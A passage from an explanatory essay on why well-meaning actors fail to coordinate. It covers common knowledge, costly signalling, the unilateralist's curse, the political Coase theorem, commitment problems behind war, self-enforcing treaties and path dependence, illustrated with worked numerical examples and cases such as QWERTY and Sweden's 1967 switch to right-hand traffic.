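But A's calculation leaves out what happens to B. Suppose both generals care only about the army's result, which is 1 for a victory and −10 for any failed attack, whichever division makes it. If A hears nothing back, attacking still scores −4.5 on average, but staying put now scores −5.0, because B may have received the message and be about to attack alone. A therefore follows the rule. So this obstacle disappears if the actors care about each other's losses as well as about winning, and have agreed on a rule in advance. Without an agreed rule, two generals who each expect the other to stay put will still do nothing, even if both care about the whole army.

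Actors who put their own group first need some approximation to common knowledge. One candidate is "common *p*-belief", which has the same endless series of levels but replaces certainty at each level with a probability of at least *p*. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) credits *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) with establishing that this is the natural approximation for studying equilibria. Actors who could coordinate with common knowledge can nearly always coordinate with common *p*-belief if *p* is close enough to 1.

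A single public event can produce common *p*-belief for a *p* close to 1, while a hundred confirmations in the electronic mail game don't produce it even for a *p* of one half. If a hundred governments sign a treaty in the same hall, each can be almost certain that the others saw it happen and that they are almost certain of this too. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, coordination can still fail among players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of smaller summits may therefore be a poor substitute for one large one. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), two players can also coordinate through a mediator who informs both in the same way, if messages fail rarely enough.

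Morris and Shin also describe a case where near-certainty is not enough. Each actor wants to match the others as closely as possible, the possible standards form a continuous range, and the best one for everyone depends on the facts. The actors can always choose the best standard if the facts are common knowledge. But with only common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, the sole equilibrium is to choose the same standard whatever the facts are. Well-meaning countries might therefore keep a safety limit that nearly all of them know is outdated, because none wants to differ from the others.

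### Trustworthy actors who don't trust each other

So far the actors have known what the others wanted, but governments usually have to guess. Trust here means believing that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Suppose two governments have the hunters' original payoffs, where disarming together is worth 4, disarming alone 0 and staying armed 3. Both would rather return cooperation, but each is only 60% sure that the other would. Each needs to be 75% sure before disarming, so both stay armed. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other.

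Declarations of goodwill don't help much, because a government planning an attack would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that costly signals can do better. Suppose a trustworthy government would scrap some of its weapons, without asking for anything in return, 90% of the time, and an untrustworthy one only 20% of the time. An observer who starts out 60% confident and sees the weapons destroyed should become

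(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 87%

confident, which is enough to disarm. If untrustworthy governments made the same gesture half the time, the figure would be only 73%, just short of the threshold. Kydd's main result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition can fail. A government might pay a lot to catch its rival off guard.

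International relations scholars disagree about how often such signals work. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even harmless states end up competing. Others think a harmless state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be convincing but is not too dangerous to make. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. That is encouraging, though the subjects risked only a little money, much less than a state that could lose a war by misplacing its trust.

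Cooperation also depends on common knowledge. In their survey *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. So a world can consist entirely of trustworthy actors and still be heavily armed, because each may fear that the others will exploit it.

### When one optimist is enough

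Doubt about others makes people do too little together, but disagreement about the facts can lead them to do too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that are all trying to do what is best for the world, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead.

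Suppose each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good. If *N* actors judge independently, they all avoid the mistake with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If ten actors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. For twenty actors, it is 88%. The average judgement of a large group tends to be good if its members' errors are independent, but the most optimistic judgement gets further from the truth as the group grows, and here the most optimistic actor determines the outcome. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm, released them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

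When every actor has a veto, the curse also works in reverse, because one actor's mistake can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, though others reflect national interests. The table assumes ten actors who each misjudge harmful steps 10% of the time and good steps 10% of the time.

| Who must approve a step | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step gets blocked |
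|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Almost never |
| At least six of the ten | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost never | 65% |

A treaty body that requires unanimity stops rash optimists from acting alone, but it also lets a single pessimist block everyone else. A majority vote does far better than either requiring unanimity or letting any member act alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors should become less likely to act or veto alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. In one of the three methods they describe, the actors share their evidence and reasoning, though this takes time, may not produce agreement and can be dangerous if the dispute is about whether to keep that evidence secret.

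Actors can also correct their own judgement, as sensible bidders do at an auction. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, so a careful bidder asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else has valued it lower, and bids less. In one version of the curse model, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting all agents, rational or not. This is a fair correction, but the calculation requires an actor to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable their judgements are.

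The remaining option is for actors to follow the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but a vote also cancels out individual mistakes. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. National rules are less useful for global risks, because the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

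The most serious objection to deference is that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether their principle would have helped in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with the same access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

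This last reply shows how much the result depends on who votes. If only those able to take a risky step can vote, the vote excludes people who thought the step such a bad idea that they never acquired the means to take it, as well as everyone else it would affect. And if people can redraw the electorate afterwards, they can use the principle to excuse almost any leak that turned out well. The principle is most convincing for steps that nobody can undo, where waiting for a vote does little harm and a mistake is permanent.

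### Errors that everyone shares

A working system of global coordination removes several of these problems by definition. If actors choose and carry out their actions jointly, no hunter waits alone for the stag, no general attacks alone, and no single optimist can commit the rest. Mistrust also can't stop them from cooperating once the system works, though it may stop them from building it.

Joint action protects much less against mistakes that the actors share. The 0.01% in the table assumes that they err independently. If all ten rely on the same study, and that study has a 10% chance of being wrong, a harmful step goes ahead 10% of the time under any of the three rules. Even if the chance that something misleads everyone at once is only 5%, and errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote approves the harmful step about 5% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared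 error, which adding voters won't reduce.

Shared errors also make people too confident. Suppose a step is as likely to be safe as not, and ten advisers who are each right 90% of the time all call it safe. If they judged independently, the odds that it is safe are 9<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If they all relied on the same study, the odds are only 9 to 1. A government that can't tell whether its advisers judged independently may take a risk it would never have knowingly accepted.

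It therefore matters whether people defer in what they do or in what they believe. Members who go along with a vote but keep their own opinion can bring an independent judgement to the next one. If they adopt the majority's opinion each time, the group will agree more and more often, and its agreement will be weaker evidence.

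## Can actors with different interests bind themselves to a deal?

Governments that prefer cooperation to conflict but put their own people first can't rely on a shared goal, so they have to bargain. Even if they find terms that suit everyone, each has to believe the others will keep to them later.

### Why bargaining ought to work

Economists' most optimistic result about bargaining goes back to Ronald Coase, who in 1960 discussed a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbour's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy crops worth $80. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he won't buy the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $65 not to buy it, and both gain. Either way, he doesn't buy the steer, and the law affects only whether the farmer has to pay him. According to the Coase theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining is costless, the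 parties will reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no Pareto improvement to make, whoever holds the rights at the start.

The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to power. Without transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing deals), a society should choose efficient policies no matter how power is distributed. A dictator whose country's economy would double under the rule of law could permit it in return for a share of the gains. This is the closest result in economics to the claim that coordination leads to better outcomes from any starting point, though an efficient deal might still leave the dictator with nearly everything.

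The original Coase theorem has held up well in laboratory experiments. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) reviews experiments in which one person has the right to choose everyone's payoffs and the others can offer money to change the choice. In the first, by Hoffman and Spitzer, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient when one person was in charge and everyone knew the payoffs. A later version by Harrison and McKee reached 97%.

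These experiments had few bargainers, and the experimenter enforced every contract. Outside the laboratory, agreement gets much harder as the number of bargainers grows. Deryugina and colleagues report that among oil companies drawing on a shared field, four or five could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve agreed on nothing. The lack of an enforcer is a deeper problem because it can ruin a deal even between two parties.

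### Who makes the powerful keep their word?

The state's courts enforce private contracts, but Acemoglu (2002) points out in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that nobody enforces a contract with the state itself. A ruler and his citizens can therefore both see a deal that would make them richer, but neither side can guarantee its part. The ruler can promise low taxes, but once people have invested, he can take everything they produce. They know this, so they don't invest. He could instead sell his power for a lifelong pension, but then he would have no way to make the citizens pay it, so he stays in power.

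A well-meaning ruler has the same commitment problem if the citizens can't tell that he means well, or if they expect a greedier successor. The problem disappears only if everyone knows that whoever holds power later will also care enough about the citizens.

Acemoglu contrasts this explanation with the view that leaders choose bad policies by mistake. North and South Korea had roughly the same income in 1950, about $770 a head. By the end of the century, the South's was about $12,000 and the North's under $1,200. The two governments may at first have disagreed sincerely about which system worked better. But he argues that by the 1980s or 1990s the North's leaders could see their system was failing, and kept it because it kept them in power. Nobody can observe their motives directly, but the commitment problem makes his reading more plausible. Even if reform had made the country rich enough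 to compensate them, it is hard to see who could have guaranteed their wealth and safety once they gave up control.

Fear of losing power can turn rulers against new technology. In *Modeling Inefficient Institutions* (2006), Acemoglu shows that an elite that only wants tax revenue should welcome better technology among the people it taxes, because they will produce more. But an elite that fears for its position may block the technology, because getting richer would also make its rivals stronger.

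Rulers sometimes keep their promises, often because they expect to continue dealing with the same people. Suppose a ruler can take 30 a year for as long as the citizens trust him, or seize 100 once and get nothing afterwards. If he has an 80% chance of staying in office each year, restraint is worth 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 on average, and he keeps his word. If the chance is 60%, restraint is worth only 75, and he seizes the 100. A ruler who expects to fall soon is therefore a bad partner for a long-term deal, even if he intends to keep it.

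Rulers can also give away some of the power that makes their promises worthless. Before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, English kings struggled to borrow because nobody could make them repay. Afterwards the king could no longer dissolve Parliament or dismiss judges at will, and Parliament had much more control over spending. Extending the vote can work similarly. Acemoglu argues that an elite facing a revolt may have to share power because the rebels know the elite could take back lesser concessions once the threat had passed.

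### A laboratory test with rulers and citizens

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, turned Acemoglu's argument into a game for 160 students in Argentina. Half played a ruler and half a citizen, though the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which produced an income of 0.5 + 2*e* and left leisure worth (1 − *e*<sup>2</sup>)/2. The total for the two players was therefore

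1 + 2*e* − *e*<sup>2</sup>/2,

which rises from 1 with no effort to 2.5 with full effort. The ruler promised a tax before the citizen worked. With probability π the promise was binding, and otherwise the ruler could set a new tax, up to the citizen's whole income.

A selfish ruler takes everything when the promise doesn't bind, so the citizen keeps any extra income only with probability π. Each small increase in effort earns the citizen 2π per unit on average and takes away leisure worth *e* per unit. The citizen should stop where the two are equal, at *e* = 2π, or work at full effort if π is at least one half.

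Each student played two practice rounds and four paid ones under one of four sets of rules, changing partners after every round. Three of the sets put π at 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Under the fourth, the ruler's promises were never binding, but the ruler could give up the power to tax in return for a payment that the citizen then had to make.

| Whose promises bind | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who gave up power |
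|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The ruler's, 25% of the time | 1.88 | 1.53 | 3.8% |
| The ruler's, 75% of the time | 2.50 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

Commitment helped, as the theory predicts, but only at high levels. Raising π from 0 to 0.25 changed the average total by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Raising it to 0.75 added 0.44. If international enforcement works the same way, a treaty body that gains a little authority may achieve nothing visible and lose support before it becomes strong enough to matter.

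The students also cooperated much more than selfish players should have when no promises were binding. Altruism probably explains some of this, since many citizens worked even though the ruler could take all their income, and honesty may explain some too. If a quarter of rulers always keep their word and citizens can't tell which, a citizen faces the same odds as when a quarter of promises are binding, and should put in half of full effort. If half of rulers are honest, citizens should put in full effort. So honesty can replace enforcement in this game, but only if enough rulers are honest.

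Under the fourth set of rules, citizens were generous enough to work even without protection, which raised the amount they had to offer rulers to give up power. When rulers gave up power, the total averaged 2.49, almost the maximum, but nearly half of them refused. The offers they refused averaged 0.74, well above the 0.5 that should have satisfied a ruler whose citizen would otherwise do no work. Because citizens kept working for them, the rulers who refused earned about 1.02 on average. The rulers who accepted had received offers averaging 1.19.

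The experiment had only 40 students under each set of rules and paid them an average of $22.50, so the exact sizes of these effects are weak evidence about governments. The experiment is better evidence that people who can see a profitable deal still lose much of its value when promises aren't binding.

### When the balance of power is about to change

States face the same problem without any ruler above them, and it can lead them to war. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to reach one. States may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and each has reasons to bluff about its own. They may also fight even when they know everything about each other, if one of them is getting stronger.

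Suppose countries A and B both claim a province that will yield 1 this year and a total of 9 in later years. A war costs each side 1, and the winner takes everything that remains. A would have a 70% chance of winning now but only 40% from next year, when B will have a new weapon. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and B can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both would do better by splitting the yield 70–30, which would give A 7 and B 3.

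B would promise this split today. But by next year B can expect 4.4 from a war (0.6 × 9 − 1), so it won't leave A more than 4.6 of the remaining 9. Even if B also gives A all of this year's yield, A gets at most 5.6 from peace. A therefore attacks, and the war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute.

If A's chance were to fall only to 60%, B would leave A up to 6.4 later to avoid a war, and peace could give A as much as 7.4. So a deal can survive a small shift in power but not a large, sudden one. Robert Powell made this the central point of *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where he argues that large, rapid shifts also lie behind some conflicts usually explained in other ways. A transformative technology that gives one country a sudden lead would produce this kind of shift.

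If both governments valued the two populations equally, A would have no reason to attack, because it wouldn't mind who got the province and the war would destroy 2 whoever won. But preferring cooperation to conflict isn't enough to prevent the attack, since A and B already do in this example. A sincere government in B isn't enough either if A expects a different one in ten years.

### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

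A treaty among many countries can also fail because each would rather let the others do the work. Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so no higher authority has to enforce it.

In a simple version, *N* identical countries decide how much to cut their pollution. Each unit cut by any country gives every country a benefit of 1, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*<sup>2</sup>/2. The marginal cost is *q*, so a country that counts only its own benefit cuts 1 unit. If *k* countries form a treaty and maximise their combined payoff, each counts the benefit to all *k* members and cuts *k* units.

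Total cuts are then *k*<sup>2</sup> + *N* − *k*, and each member gets

*k*<sup>2</sup> + *N* − *k* − *k*<sup>2</sup>/2.

If one member leaves, it cuts only 1 unit, and the *k* − 1 who remain cut *k* − 1 units each. The leaver gets

(*k* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + *N* − *k* + 1 − 1/2.

Staying is at least as good as leaving if *k*<sup>2</sup>/2 ≥ (*k* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 1/2, which simplifies to

*k*<sup>2</sup> − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

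So *k* can't be more than 3, however many countries there are.

With ten countries, each gets a payoff of 9.5 without a treaty and 50 if all ten join. But a country that leaves the full treaty gets 81.5, because the other nine still cut 9 units each. A believable threat to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves would deter this, but the nine can't make one, because they would get 41.5 each by carrying on without the leaver and only 9.5 by giving up.

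A treaty of three achieves about 12% of the possible gain when there are ten countries, and about 0.1% when there are a hundred. Barrett found that larger treaties can hold if the cost and benefit curves have other shapes, but only where full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. The countries in his model choose only once and can punish a country that leaves only by cutting less themselves, so the limit of three isn't a forecast for real treaties.

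The result disappears if every country weighs everyone's gains equally. Each country then counts a benefit of *N* from every unit it cuts, so with or without a treaty it cuts *N* units, which is the best level for the world. Suppose instead that each country gives the other nine countries' payoffs a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and that treaty members maximise the sum of what each of them cares about. A country outside the treaty then cuts 1 + 9*w* units.

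| Weight on others' payoffs | Cut by each outsider | Largest stable treaty | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 10 | No treaty needed | 100% |

Caring about others doesn't make the treaty bigger. A treaty of three is barely stable among selfish countries, and leaving it becomes worthwhile if they give others' welfare any weight above 0 and below 1. Caring improves outcomes almost entirely through what countries do without being bound, so the number of signatories can be a poor measure of how well countries are cooperating.

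### Paying others to agree

Paying reluctant countries to join can enlarge a treaty only if the original members have already found some way to bind themselves. In the ten-country example, a treaty's three members get 11.5 each and an outsider gets 15.5. If a fourth country joined, all four would get 14, so the newcomer would lose 1.5 and each existing member would gain 2.5. The three could compensate the newcomer with 0.5 each and still be better off by 2, but each would then have 13.5 and could get 15.5 by leaving.

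Payments should work better if the promise to pay is binding. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2021), in *Governing climate geoengineering*, tested this with 264 students at the University of Bologna. Teams of two represented countries that could each cool the planet cheaply but wanted different amounts of cooling. The team that wanted the most could produce it alone, and the others had to live with the result. Unlike the countries in the unilateralist's curse, these teams agreed about the facts but wanted different outcomes.

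Each team started a round with 150 tokens. It paid 4 for every unit of cooling it produced and lost 10 for every unit by which total cooling differed from its ideal level, which was 2, 6 or 10. In a pair with ideals of 2 and 10, if the second team produces 10 units and the first none, the first ends with 70 tokens and the second with 110. If the second produces only 2, the first ends with 150 and the second with 62. The cut gains the first team 80 tokens and loses the second 48, so both are better off if the first pays the second any amount between 48 and 80 to make it.

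Some teams could offer any other team any payment if that team limited its cooling. Others used a treaty with a short menu of offers. In groups of six, the treaty also pooled the payments. In both cases, the computer transferred the money automatically if the recipient met the condition. The best possible total for a group of six was 716 tokens.

| Groups of six teams | Average cooling | Average total payoff |
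|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 586 |
| Free bargaining | 9.5 | 605 |
| Treaty | 8.2 | 633 |
| Best possible | 6.0 | 716 |

The treaty raised the total by 8%, about a third of the possible gain. The smaller rise under free bargaining could easily have been due to chance. In groups of two, neither system raised the total by a statistically significant amount, though the treaty did reduce cooling.

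A lack of commitment can't explain this failure, because nobody could break a promise to pay. When pairs bargained freely, only 28% of the offers to the team that wanted more cooling would have left that team better off, compared with 79% under the treaty. In larger groups, the payers had trouble choosing whom to pay. Ghidoni and colleagues found little sign that confusion, low stakes or spite was responsible. But the teams couldn't talk to each other, and experiments on the Coase theorem suggest that face-to-face bargaining helps. Diplomats can talk, but they deal with far more parties and know less about what each wants.

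Governments have sometimes made such payments work. In 1972 France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to compensate a French potash mine for dumping less salt in the Rhine. The Netherlands, which suffered the damage downstream, covered 34% of the cost. The talks were difficult enough that the Dutch at one point recalled their ambassador from Paris. Finland spent a decade trying to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia, but failed, partly because of the disorder after the Soviet collapse and partly because contracts there were hard to enforce.

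### Making it costly to leave

Governments can also link one issue to another. If one country cares most about fishing rights and its neighbour about river pollution, each can give way on what it values less. Linkage can also discourage cheating if a country that breaks the pollution agreement loses its fishing rights. In the ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so all ten will stay if membership brings another benefit that is worth more than that and that members can deny to outsiders.

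A climate club uses trade to hold countries to a deal. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his simulations, only treaties with minimal emissions cuts were stable without penalties, but modest tariffs could hold a large club together. The threat is fairly believable because a tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, whereas punishing a leaver by cutting emissions less also hurts the punishers. But a higher carbon price requires a higher tariff to support it, and Nordhaus assumes that governments don't retaliate with tariffs of their own, as real ones might.

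These penalties work only if the other countries find out about the cheating. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 3 a year to each country, and secretly breaking it is worth 5 a year until the others notice and abandon it, after which everyone gets 1 a year. If each country values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Cheating that goes unnoticed for *t* years is worth 25 − 20 × 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 14.8 for three years and 16.8 for four. Countries therefore do better by keeping the agreement if inspectors would catch cheating within three years, but not if they would take four.

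Most treaties can still work if cheating goes undetected for a few years, because the cheater will still need the other parties afterwards. That may not be true of a technology that could give one country a lasting military lead. A country that expects to finish ahead has little to fear from losing trade or goodwill later, so inspectors would have to find the violation before the country gained that lead. Governments would have to give each other very close access to their most sensitive work, unless someone can build an enforcer that no single state controls, perhaps an AI system. A rival could use that access to catch up or to plan an attack.

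## How firmly do past choices hold societies in place?

Even a deal that everyone would keep has to start from the standards, buildings and laws that earlier generations left behind, some of which may be worse than the alternatives people once had. A society's starting point matters little if it can change these as soon as its members agree to. Otherwise, two equally well-meaning societies may have very different prospects because of accidents long ago.

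### How small events grow

The simplest model of path dependence is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance that the first two draws are both red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both are blue is the same. That leaves a 1/3 chance of one of each.

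The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early draws have the most influence. Drawing red first raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%, whereas drawing red from an urn that already holds 500 balls of each colour raises it by only 0.05 percentage points.

Neither colour takes over completely in this version. That would require stronger feedback, with each draw doing more to raise the chance of drawing the same colour again. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. After one red, the chance of another is 4/5, rising to 9/10 and then 16/17 if red keeps coming up, and there is a 54% chance that nobody will ever draw blue again. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) cites a theorem that if the feedback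 is strong enough, one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, though nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be.

The economist Brian Arthur, who helped prove that theorem, found the same pattern in competition between technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because manufacturers learn from experience or users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else.

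In Arthur's model, people arrive in random order and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to the people who prefer it and 5 to the others, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it. Once A is six adopters ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another user. On average, it takes only 36 arrivals for one of the technologies to get that far ahead.

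If each earlier adopter instead reduces a technology's value by 1, accidents cancel out. When A gets six adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer A choose B, so the market stays almost evenly divided.

With increasing returns, a government that wants to change the outcome has to act early. At the start, a subsidy of just over 5 would persuade someone who prefers A to choose B. When A is 100 adopters ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 105. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse such an outcome, which may not be the most efficient one. He also finds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make the problem worse.

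### The keyboard that started an argument

David's article made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of this process. Christopher Latham Sholes developed most of the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming, and Remington began producing his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and better mechanisms were making the jamming problem irrelevant. Some rival machines used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

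David gives three reasons why the QWERTY keyboard layout became entrenched. Offices chose keyboards based on what typists knew, and typists chose their training based on what offices owned. Each layout also became cheaper to use as it spread. Finally, typists couldn't easily retrain, while manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which August Dvorak's layout supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

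*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), in which they restated their case for a wider audience in Reason, describes the Navy report on the two keyboards. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen given extra QWERTY training gained only 28%. But the report measured the two groups' speeds differently, and one of the differences alone cut the QWERTY group's apparent gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

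In a more careful study for the US government in the 1950s, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak keyboards. They needed over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. Strong then compared them with ten equally skilled QWERTY typists, who improved faster with further training. In one small study in the 1970s, typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak, while in another they had reached only 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Kay (2013) also defends QWERTY in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that the layout and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

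The critics have the better evidence, although retraining studies only show whether existing typists should switch, not which keyboard people should adopt if nobody had learned to type yet. QWERTY may well have survived partly by accident, but nobody has shown that it causes a large loss.

### Which mistakes can coordination undo?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people use the term "path dependence" for three very different situations. They illustrate these with the victory of VHS over Betamax, a rival format for home video. If the formats were equally good, VHS may have won by luck, but nobody lost anything. They call this first-degree path dependence. In the second degree, Betamax turns out to be better, but nobody could have known this when it mattered. In the third degree, people could have known that they were choosing the worse format,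 and had some feasible way of avoiding the mistake or still have a way of correcting it. Only this last situation involves a remediable error, the kind that coordination could fix. (Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS actually won because its tapes could record for longer.)

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that this definition almost automatically makes serious errors rare. If everyone would gain from a change even after the full cost of organising it, rational people would probably have made it already. David argues that people usually stay in a worse arrangement because of the cost of getting everyone to move together, which may be very high.

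Better coordination reduces the cost of organising a change. Suppose a new standard would bring benefits worth 100, but the equipment would cost 60 and organising the change would cost 50. The change isn't worth making, so the old standard doesn't count as a remediable error. If better institutions cut the cost of organising to 10, the change becomes worthwhile and the old standard does count as a remediable error. But if the equipment costs 120, no amount of coordination makes an immediate change worthwhile, and even people who share an impartial goal should keep the old standard until the existing equipment wears out.

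Companies can sometimes coordinate adopters for profit. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. Suppose each further adopter adds 0.1 to A's value for all its users, or 0.3 to B's. A hundred buyers would then get about 20 each if they all chose A, and about 34 each if they all chose B.

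Liebowitz and Margolis point out that well-informed buyers can all choose B. But they can also get stuck with A, because someone who buys B alone gets only about 4. They are like hunters who would rather catch a stag but expect each other to go after hares. A company that owned B could get buyers to switch by paying early adopters and charging later buyers more. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this opportunity for profit would go unused for long if somebody owns the better technology and knows that it is better.

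This reply doesn't work for things that nobody owns, such as constitutions or the rules of the road. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their claim to private markets and acknowledge that economists know less about other settings.

David thinks governments should often try to keep options open for longer, rather than pick winners. Changing a choice is easiest at the start, when people know least about its consequences. For example, Remington's engineers never imagined that people would write touch-typing manuals. But waiting leaves people without a standard in the meantime, so a government has to judge how soon it is likely to learn anything useful.

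### Moving everyone at once

Railways in the southern United States replaced a worse track gauge in two days. By the 1880s most American lines had rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, but most southern lines had rails 5 feet apart, so freight going north had to be moved to another train or the cars had to have their wheels changed. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. A southern company that converted alone would therefore have gained a better connection to the North but lost its connections with its neighbours.

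On 31 May and 1 June 1886, railway companies in the southern United States moved one rail inwards by about three inches along roughly 13,000 miles of track. The companies already belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates, and Daniel Gross argues in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020) that this may have made the conversion possible. Using records of shipments on individual routes, he finds that a lot of freight moved from steamships to railways. But total shipments didn't grow and prices didn't fall, so the companies kept the gains. A more competitive industry might have passed on more of the benefit to customers, if it had managed to convert.

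Sweden made a similar change when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. But drivers couldn't safely change sides one at a time, so everyone had to switch at once. In 1955 about 83% of voters rejected the switch in an advisory referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963. After four years of preparation and publicity, drivers stopped shortly before five in the morning on 3 September 1967, crossed to the other side and waited for the signal to continue. Accidents fell for a while, probably because people drove more carefully, and then returned to roughly their earlier level.

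In both cases, an organisation that could reach everyone set a date, and the new standard then needed little enforcement. Nobody gains, for example, by driving towards oncoming traffic. The railways also had a cheap way to convert, and few Swedes depended on driving on the left for their livelihood. Parliament's decision shows that a society can sometimes leave an established standard without everyone's consent, although overriding 83% of voters is much easier to defend for a traffic rule than for a constitution.

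### Rules that create their own defenders

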